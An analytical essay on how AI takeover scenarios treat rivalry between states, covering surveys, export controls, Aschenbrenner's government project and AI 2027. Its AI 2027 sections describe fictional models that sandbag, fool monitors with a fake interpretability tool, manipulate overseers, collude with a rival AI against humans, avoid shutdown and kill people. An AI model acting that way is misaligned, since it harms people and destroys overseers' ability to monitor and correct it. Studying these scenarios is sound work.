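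Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the earlier pace. If progress is 100 times as fast, a lead of under four months would be enough. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world in such a future.

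The illustration is weaker than the general argument. In it, the lead shrinks to six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only at 60 times the speed or more. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version. Nationalization still matters in the story because it gives the leader money and perhaps secrecy, both of which help it extend its lead.

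Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* gives rivalry between states a much larger role. AI systems gradually take over factories, investment and weapons design, until people can judge them only by results. The American defence establishment no longer has any idea what a war would look like. Its top priority is for the economic boom to move as fast in the United States as in China, because even a few years' delay might make the United States irrelevant. Later, many people are frightened, and they still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down. But a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its AI systems can forecast what would happen if China carried on.

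In Christiano's story, the first obstacle to stopping is a foreign rival. The characters are also enjoying new houses and better products, and they can't point to any clear harm. The follow-up attributes the pressure mainly to economic benefit and shareholders, which is only part of the explanation, so someone who read only that summary would probably look for a remedy in company law.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the production web story in three versions. In one, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then compete for investment by loosening their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens eventually ask for a shutdown, their governments find that shutting the companies down would mean civil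 war against them and everyone who depends on them.

### How war became a separate category

A survey from the year before the taxonomy helps explain why states had such a small role in these scenarios. In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that had happened.

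| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One AI rapidly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | 18% |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | 16% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

These shares are only a rough guide. The published summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reports averages of 15 to 18 percent for each of the five named scenarios, so war and misuse should total at least 30 percent. The discrepancy may have arisen because respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who thought it at least 70 percent likely. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

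The three takeover scenarios together received about half the probability, and the taxonomy was built on them. It reasonably left out war and misuse, which are not AI takeovers, but this put the scenarios in which states matter most into a different field of study. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains that the war option meant a war between countries, not one against AI. Such a war could result from a race between states, in which one country might get militarily valuable AI first and press its advantage, or its rivals might see this coming and strike before it could.

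A survey respondent might have feared that the same race would lead a government to rely on a misaligned model. This fear belonged under one of the takeover scenarios, because the war option required deliberate human actions to be the immediate cause of the catastrophe. Yet the survey's descriptions of the takeover scenarios didn't mention states. Part 2 of "What failure looks like" makes the war and takeover options even harder to separate, because a conflict between states is one of the crises that could give its AIs a chance to take over. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett acknowledged that their options might overlap.

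In an overview of misuse, the Center on Long-Term Risk similarly distinguishes between catastrophes that result from human decisions and takeovers by misaligned AI. Its examples of misuse include an unusually destructive war fought with aligned AI. If a government deploys an untrusted model because it fears a rival, and the model takes over, the catastrophe fits both categories.

Researchers' specialities may have reinforced the split. Respondents who worked in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about alignment failures. Astral Codex Ten estimates the difference from the survey's graphs at roughly 15 percent versus 10.

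### Deployment decisions and structural risk

Two works from these years examined competition much more closely. In his report, Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an AI that will later seek power against their wishes. The people deciding might work for a laboratory, a company or a government. They can deploy the system, test it further, retrain it or scrap it, and they don't know that it is misaligned. Their beliefs depend partly on how hard they have looked for misalignment and whether the AI is deceiving them. They weigh the dangers against profit, prestige, power for themselves or their country, the chance to cure diseases, the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to stop someone else from deploying a similar system first.

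Racing is therefore only one of several reasons for deployment in Carlsmith's report. An overconfident laboratory with no rivals could make the same mistake. Competition makes the mistake more likely, and the risks developers take can escalate. One developer accepts more risk to keep its position, its competitors do the same, and the first must then accept still more or drop out. In a military conflict, some people might even knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent loss of power.

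Carlsmith is concerned about systems that perform well in tests. He doesn't expect obviously faulty ones to cause the trouble, because they wouldn't be useful. The report compares the systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and can design vaccines or win wars in return for food and entertainment. Even if the chimpanzees were known to be dangerous, somebody would use them, and those who refused would fall behind. The report's list of temptations includes "rival nations" gaining power, along with pandemics and trillions of dollars.

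Carlsmith also argues that competition does not always erode safety. Drug companies race to be first, but regulation, legal liability and market forces limit how careless they can be. This is a good objection to models in which rivalry automatically leads to disaster, though it is weaker for states, which have no regulator above them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already made that point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse because it directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises from people's situation and the incentives it creates. One example is the theory that Europe's railway timetables helped bring about the First World War by forcing states to mobilise quickly and completely. In this theory, the railways worked as intended and nobody misused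 them.

Their best example of structure affecting AI is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected her early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Different incentives would have helped, and better engineers might have too.

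Lawmakers and courts can change such incentives within a country. To show how much harder this is between countries, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons. Work thought the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and were putting it at a disadvantage by "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest shared norms, institutions and treaties, with ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that even rivals can sometimes agree on such measures.

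The argument connected rivalry between states to unsafe AI two years before the taxonomy, though structural risk is broader than AI takeover and the Uber car had no hidden goals. Scenario writers knew the argument, and Critch cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe as well as the 2013 race model.

### Governments without choices

The older work discussed competition at length, including competition between states, but seldom treated governments as actors whose choices could change the outcome. For example, the follow-up lists crucial decisions such as developing transformative AI, automating on a large scale and responding inadequately to warning signs, but it specifies who makes them only for the soft takeoff. It also explicitly sets aside the question of what governments and companies would choose.

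"Responding inadequately" could mean different things for a company and a government. A company can fix or withdraw its product, while a government can also license every laboratory, merge them, take one over, sabotage a foreign project or propose mutual inspections to its rival. Carlsmith allows for a government that makes deployment decisions, but gives it the same options as a company.

The structural view partly explains why. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one actor's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. Critch goes further and argues that competitive pressure would lead to the production web whichever company or institution took each step, because others would replace any that held back. That is plausible for one company among thousands but much less so for the United States or China, because either government can change the rules for every company under it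 and the incentives of the other government.

Governments' options come up mostly in passing. Kokotajlo mentions that countries might pool their research against a leader, but doubts this would work because AI progress depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. In Christiano's scenario, states sign treaties against some of the worst abuses, although nobody understands how the treaties work. Christiano never describes anyone proposing that the United States and China stop together, which would be the obvious further step because the Americans keep going for fear of stopping alone.

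## 2022 to 2024: governments enter the scenarios

On October 7, 2022, the United States cut China off from the chips used to train the most advanced AI, in an open attempt to hold back its AI development. Until then, most takeover scenarios had kept rivalry between the two countries in the background. Over the next two years, writers on AI risk gave governments much larger roles.

### The chip controls

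The new rules covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Chips need fast connections to work together in a data centre, but not in single machines such as game consoles, so Chinese buyers could still get powerful chips with slower connections for those machines. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal. The ban covered every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there, because narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling its best chips to a Chinese military university, but the university kept getting them through shell companies and built more supercomputers.

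CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes four US restrictions that worked together. One stopped China from buying the best AI chips. The other three made it hard for China to produce its own by restricting access to the leading chip design software, American manufacturing equipment, and the American components needed to build that equipment. The United States had previously tried to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind, but now it was trying to push China below the level it had already reached. US officials closed loopholes in the rules in October 2023, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

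The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies the controls by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. The announcement doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reports that the bureau also linked the rules to national security adviser Jake Sullivan's goal, set that September, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

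In the 2013 race model, the lead is a matter of luck. With the export controls, the US government tried to enlarge it, though the effect on takeover risk is unclear. A longer lead gives American developers more time to investigate an untrusted model. But a country has more reason to fear a rival's success if that rival tries to shut down parts of its chip industry, so enmity may rise along with the lead. China was also preparing to do without American suppliers, and had been buying far more chipmaking equipment than the market seemed to need in anticipation of a ban.

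### The AI race as a source of catastrophe

The following year, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divided the dangers of AI into malicious use, the AI race, accidents caused by careless organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. The 2021 taxonomy had listed competitive pressures under "other variables", but the 2023 paper made the race a category of its own, alongside rogue AIs. The paper defined the race as competitive pressures on both armies and companies that could lead them to deploy AI unsafely, even though this is in nobody's interest.

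In their account of military automation, AI can react to battlefield events faster than officers can, so each army that automates leaves its opponents less time to decide. In an illustrative story, military leaders fear a surprise attack and reluctantly give AI systems the power to retaliate. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to do so. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

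This resembles Automated War, the 2021 scenario in which countries put AI in charge of their forces, but it explains more fully why governments would do so. It also requires only a malfunction. The outcome is an accidental war between states rather than an AI takeover, because the AI systems aren't seeking power.

A second military example is closer to takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back would bring a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They suggest rational leaders might accept the 10 percent risk because they see defeat as the end of their country. If automating would rule out defeat, even leaders who thought defeat only about a tenth as bad as extinction would accept that risk. But this result depends heavily on the 99 percent figure. If holding back meant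 a 20 percent chance of defeat, leaders would have to think defeat at least half as bad as extinction to accept the same risk.

Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Boeing hurried to update its 737 to compete with Airbus, and inadequate testing and pilot training contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. AI companies may release systems early for similar reasons. Other companies then replace workers with AI because their competitors do, until people have lost the skills to manage without it and switching it off would be too disruptive.

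Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition could shape AI's goals. Developers copy the most successful systems, so traits that help a system succeed will spread. An AI that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and may make more money if the fines are small. This goes further than most of the earlier scenarios, in which competition explained why people deployed misaligned AI but not why the AI was misaligned. The argument is strongest where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect. Where customers or courts can see the harm, competition may favour better-behaved systems.

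The race also contributes more directly to loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hurried research team with a poor safety culture, which leads it to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. Its work speeds up development, which increases competitive pressure and leaves less time to learn how to control the models. Eventually someone releases a powerful system that people can't control. Losing control is deadlier if an arms race has given AI better weapons.

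Hendrycks and colleagues call all four dangers "proximate causes", but in this chain of events the race mostly causes harm through the others. It gives people reasons to deploy a system that they don't fully control, and the takeover then results from the system's own pursuit of power. They describe control as an inherent problem with the technology, so it would remain even if every race ended. They still think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they don't estimate how much risk would remain without a race.

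### Aschenbrenner's government project

Hendrycks and colleagues recommended public control of general-purpose AI as one way to reduce the risks of a race. A year later, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would take charge of AI development to win such a race. He made the prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he published in June 2024.

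In the forecast, AI outperforms people with doctorates at solving problems by 2025 or 2026. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps of AI that hacks critical systems or helps novices make biological weapons. Someone may also discover Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington begin to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers are moving to a secure site while Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

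Aschenbrenner thinks this could happen without literal nationalization. The laboratories might work under defence contracts, as Boeing does, or enter a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. They would "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks) agree to merge. This would combine soft nationalization, which also features in AI 2027, with extensive control by the security state.

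Aschenbrenner supports the forecast with two precedents. American officials were slow to take Covid seriously in early 2020, but within weeks Congress was spending more than a tenth of the country's annual output on the response. Einstein wrote to warn the president about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. These cases show that the government can move suddenly from neglect to enormous effort, but it did so during a pandemic and a world war, and the danger from AI may never be so obvious. In June 2026 the Cairo Review still described the government as neither owning nor operating the leading laboratories, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is 2028.

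The main argument for the project is the threat of theft. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues that China could compete on hardware, because it can make adequate chips and in a decade had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The American advantage would then be better algorithms, which might soon help as much as a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times larger. But spies can steal algorithms. *Lock Down the Labs* points out that they can also steal a finished model, since it is only a large computer file. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could use it to build better ones, and might overtake the United States by taking less care.

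Stopping a determined Chinese effort would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably couldn't manage this. He also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that start-ups under commercial pressure can't be relied on to put safety first.

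The threat of theft is a good reason for laboratories to accept the government's help, but it doesn't follow that they should merge or let officials decide what they train. Merging might not prevent theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an article on how to secure a national project, states that China has almost certainly already penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, a merger would bring the spies into the combined project unless vetting caught them.

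### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a longer lead would make AI safer. During an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, developers might need to delay for six months to make sure they could trust their systems. Developers with a two-year lead could do this, but he expects that with only a two-month lead they would almost certainly continue without the delay.

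The essay describes how hard the decision might be. Officials have ambiguous test results and some signs that the next AI may go wrong. They are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. AI 2027 later branched at a similar choice.

The 2013 model supports part of this argument, since a team that can see its rivals' positions takes more precautions when it is further ahead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take precautions. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could decide a war, which would give a government a strong reason to keep all of it. If the government gained its lead by going faster, dangerous systems would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them.

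The size of the lead also depends on China's response. Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese government had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, but he expected that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country's own actions influence how likely its adversary is to race. An American crash programme might therefore prompt China to race when it otherwise would not have.

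Aschenbrenner has little hope for a safety treaty, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. *IV. The Project* instead proposes that an alliance of democracies take the lead and then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they give up their own projects. Stafford and Trager had modelled a similar bargain, which works at high stakes only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. An overwhelming lead, which Aschenbrenner wants for safety, could therefore make the offer less credible.

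### The proposal to Congress

The idea of a government project reached Congress five months after the essays appeared. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The commission's definition of AGI includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

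The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders American suppliers must fill first. The recommendation doesn't call for the government to own or merge the companies. It might amount to soft nationalization or only to generous funding, depending on how much control the contracts gave officials.

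Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that developers could slow down without falling behind, but the commission didn't say in its recommendation how anyone would keep AGI under control. It also proposed tighter export controls and a task force to limit China's access to advanced technology, so its programme would have sped up American projects and slowed Chinese ones.

The commission can only advise. The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners and described a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China, but little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate the AI industry. The government could therefore have become a major customer of AI companies without regulating them more strictly.

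### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined whether merging Western AGI projects would be a good idea. The paper is a rough research note, and they stress how uncertain they are. Their question is narrower than whether governments should be involved, because a government can work closely with several separate projects.

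A single project would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful, because it gives them reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

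Pooling all the West's computing power in one project might speed up the work and lengthen the West's lead over China, which would let the project go more slowly later. But bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to accept a pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

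The 2013 model can show how a merger might ease one race and intensify another. Suppose an American company is 3 months ahead of a domestic rival and 12 months ahead of a Chinese project, and each month is worth 0.05 on the model's capability scale. Enmity is 0.3 between the American companies and 0.9 between the countries. When all the competitors can see each other's positions, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity. That gives 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 for the domestic rival and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for the Chinese project. The leader has to choose the lower figure to keep both from trying to overtake it.

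| Situation | Lead over domestic rival | Lead over China | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | 3 months | 12 months | 0.5 |
| Merger, no Chinese response | No rival | 12 months | 0.67 |
| Merger, China halves the gap | No rival | 6 months | 0.33 |

In this example, the merger removes a rival that is close behind the leader but not very hostile. The remaining rival, China, is much more hostile, so the leader needs a lead of nine months instead of three to reach the same safety of 0.5. The merger therefore makes disaster more likely if China's response cuts the American lead to less than nine months. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the result depends so much on how China reacts.

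Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the resources for a major effort and would have a stronger motive. They also doubt that security requires a merger, because the government could provide or impose strong protection at several companies.

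They worry most about the concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would be closely tied to the government, and without competitive pressure to sell its best systems, it could keep them for itself. A small group could then find it easier to build AI with secret loyalties and use it to seize power. That would be a human coup rather than an AI takeover, but the lack of independent experts might also help a misaligned model go unnoticed.

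Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might be limited to the initial large-scale training and safety tests, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a very powerful project could ignore such rules. A monopoly would sell its services only as long as the policy lasted, because it wouldn't need the sales to survive as competing companies do.

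They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also think it would probably intensify the race with China and wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. This judgement depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many others estimate. Someone who thought the risk much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for even a modest reduction in racing. They might also be wrong that a merger would intensify the race, since China may lack the computing power to respond.

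Aschenbrenner considers some form of government project inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the government will very likely want to be heavily involved, but don't think this must lead to a single project. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two projects could split the revenue and both profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. One of their alternatives is to keep several companies and require each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. This could restrain the domestic race without a merger, and it might alarm China less than a new Manhattan Project would.

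## April 2025: AI 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

Aschenbrenner had imagined officials considering a delay just after China stole their model. A year later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described what might happen before and after such a moment, mostly month by month.

The five authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, scrapping the draft and starting over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This led to an ending in which AI kills almost everyone. They then wrote a second, more hopeful ending that splits off from the first in October 2027. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later and they have since moved them later still.

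The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain leads in the United States, three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and DeepCent leads in China.

### How the American lead shrinks to two months

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with a research multiplier. A company with a multiplier of 10 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI.

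In AI 2027's scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has roughly 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, partly because American export controls have left it short of chips. Its leader has long distrusted software companies, but because China is behind, hardliners persuade him that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he begins to nationalise AI research. The companies first share ideas, then computing power and models, and their best researchers eventually merge into a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80 percent of China's new chips go to a guarded zone at a nuclear power station.

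The American government gets involved more slowly. In late 2026 the Defense Department becomes a bigger customer. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which hacks almost as well as the best humans and triples the pace of the company's research. Someone suggests nationalization, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, and China then steals Agent-2.

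The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already sealed off much of its computing power. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft shortens the American lead and increases enmity, and in the 2013 race model each of those changes makes the leader take fewer precautions.

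By May, the new security rules require a clearance for anyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their access or their jobs. So do people sympathetic to AI safety, because officials fear they might talk to the press. The project therefore loses some of the people most likely to raise an alarm. Britain's AI safety institute knows nothing about the new models. OpenBrain had promised to share them before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, and it is keeping its best models for itself.

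By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. China's one advantage is that almost all of its share goes to a single project, while the American share is split between competitors. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent is two months behind.

At a multiplier of 25, two months of research produces about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, so each month of delay now loses far more progress than it did when people did the research. American defence officials have started to ask whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. There is also some reassurance in the multipliers, though nobody in the story mentions it. At a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need five months to do what OpenBrain does in two, so OpenBrain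 would not immediately lose its lead by pausing briefly unless DeepCent's own AI was speeding up quickly.

China wants an arms control treaty because it is behind, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. Officials in Washington sketch what a treaty might contain, including a joint halt if someone found evidence of AI going rogue, but they prefer to extend the American lead. They also draw up plans to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese data centres.

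### Why OpenBrain's researchers distrust Agent-4

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's progress on algorithms every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned mainly because of a training mistake that has nothing to do with China and that a company without competitors could also make. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the training process couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ended up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

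Hurry makes the mistake more likely, though. The previous model, Agent-3, was supposed to help align Agent-4, and AI 2027 lists decision-makers' reluctance to give up performance for safety among the reasons it fails. In March, OpenBrain had also switched to models that think in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes them more capable but prevents people from following their reasoning. AI 2027 says that if models at this stage still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

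The researchers' case against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Copies of it do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, which suggests that the original was deliberately underperforming. Detectors for thoughts about deception and takeover keep going off, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably find or remove this kind of scheming. But the detectors are known to give false alarms, and the experiments show only that a misaligned model could escape notice, not that Agent-4 is misaligned.

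The summary on the AI 2027 website makes the evidence sound firmer than the full story does. In the summary, researchers discover before the decision that their AI has lied to them about its research. In the full story, they establish this only afterwards, and only in the slowdown ending. This matters for judging the people involved, because in the full story they are deciding about a model they don't trust, and only the reader knows that it is misaligned.

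By this time OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for much of its daily work, including cybersecurity. The company gave it that job because it excels at hacking and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. Out of fear of a rival, OpenBrain has therefore put an untrusted model in charge of defences that ought to help contain it.

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind.

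### One committee, two votes

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China call for a pause. The White House is worried about misalignment, jobs and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to jointly manage the project. Over about a year, the government has gone from being OpenBrain's customer to being its security partner and then a joint manager of the project.

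The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if they keep trusting it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both options seem extreme and unlikely to the opponents. The chief executive, who pretends to be neutral, suggests giving Agent-4 some extra safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

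The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Up to that point, the only difference between the two endings is how two of the ten members vote.

AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' fears of misalignment. But in the race ending, the public is just as angry and the members have heard the same warnings. According to the summary, the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow their research, which is a motive against slowing down that would exist without China.

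### How Agent-5 uses the rivalry

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the rules it wants Agent-4 to follow, retrains the model a little and announces that it has made it safer. The warning signs go away because Agent-4 has become more careful.

Agent-4's main job is to help build its successor, Agent-5, which it designs with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but most of them can't understand what it is doing, and Agent-4 is on its side.

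Agent-5 has read the company's emails and messages, so it knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and it ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

Agent-5 then asks the committee for more freedom, arguing that it could help with weapons research, carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that this argument isn't hard to win, because the committee has already decided that the model is probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. The members gladly grant the request. According to the summary, the AI uses the race "as an excuse" to get people to deploy it more widely, which they wanted to do anyway.

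By now DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods and lets the race continue.

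This exchange shows more about racing than the October vote does. In October, the leaders considered a two-month lead too small to risk, yet a month later they treat a three-month lead as a reason to press on. Aschenbrenner had argued that a longer lead would give developers time to be careful, but these leaders treat a lead of any length as a reason for speed. They are also no longer acting mainly out of fear. A verified pause would have frozen the American lead, so they would have lost little to China by accepting one, but they would have given up the chance of outright victory.

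Their refusal might still be reasonable if they thought China would cheat. The story doesn't say that they considered this, and it covers the president's decision in only a few lines.

In December, senior officials and members of Congress begin consulting Agent-5 for hours a day. This is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. During 2028, Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and promises to deliver weapons that can counter them within a few months. This overcomes the generals' unease about taking people out of military decisions. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States.

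Those systems are misaligned too. Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same in Agent-5's place, and the two have agreed to support each other against humans. Each government is therefore arming itself on the advice of an AI that is secretly working with the enemy's AI. The military build-up gives both AIs factories and robots. By the end of the year, AI-run industrial zones are producing a million new robots a month.

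In 2029 the two countries make peace. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would serve the interests of Americans and Chinese alike. International monitors watch the Americans install it. But Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. In 2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

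The race between the two states ends before the killing starts. Their rivalry makes the takeover possible by getting the AI systems deployed and armed. Peace in 2029 doesn't undo this, because by then people rely on the same systems to design and check the treaty. An agreement in November 2027 might have helped, because officials could still have switched Agent-5 off then.

### Racing in the slowdown ending

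If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to coordinate. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The company also brings in several dozen outside experts and makes its alignment team about five times as strong.

The researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 saved at different times and ask them the same questions about its past work. The copies contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the thoughts of AI systems like itself, and had hidden the method so it could align the next model to its own goals. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

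The replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so they would notice any serious plot. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

Losing that much speed threatens the American lead, so the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The companies' leaders could have fought this in court but accept it in return for places in the merged project. This soft nationalization is meant to let the United States take more care without losing to China.

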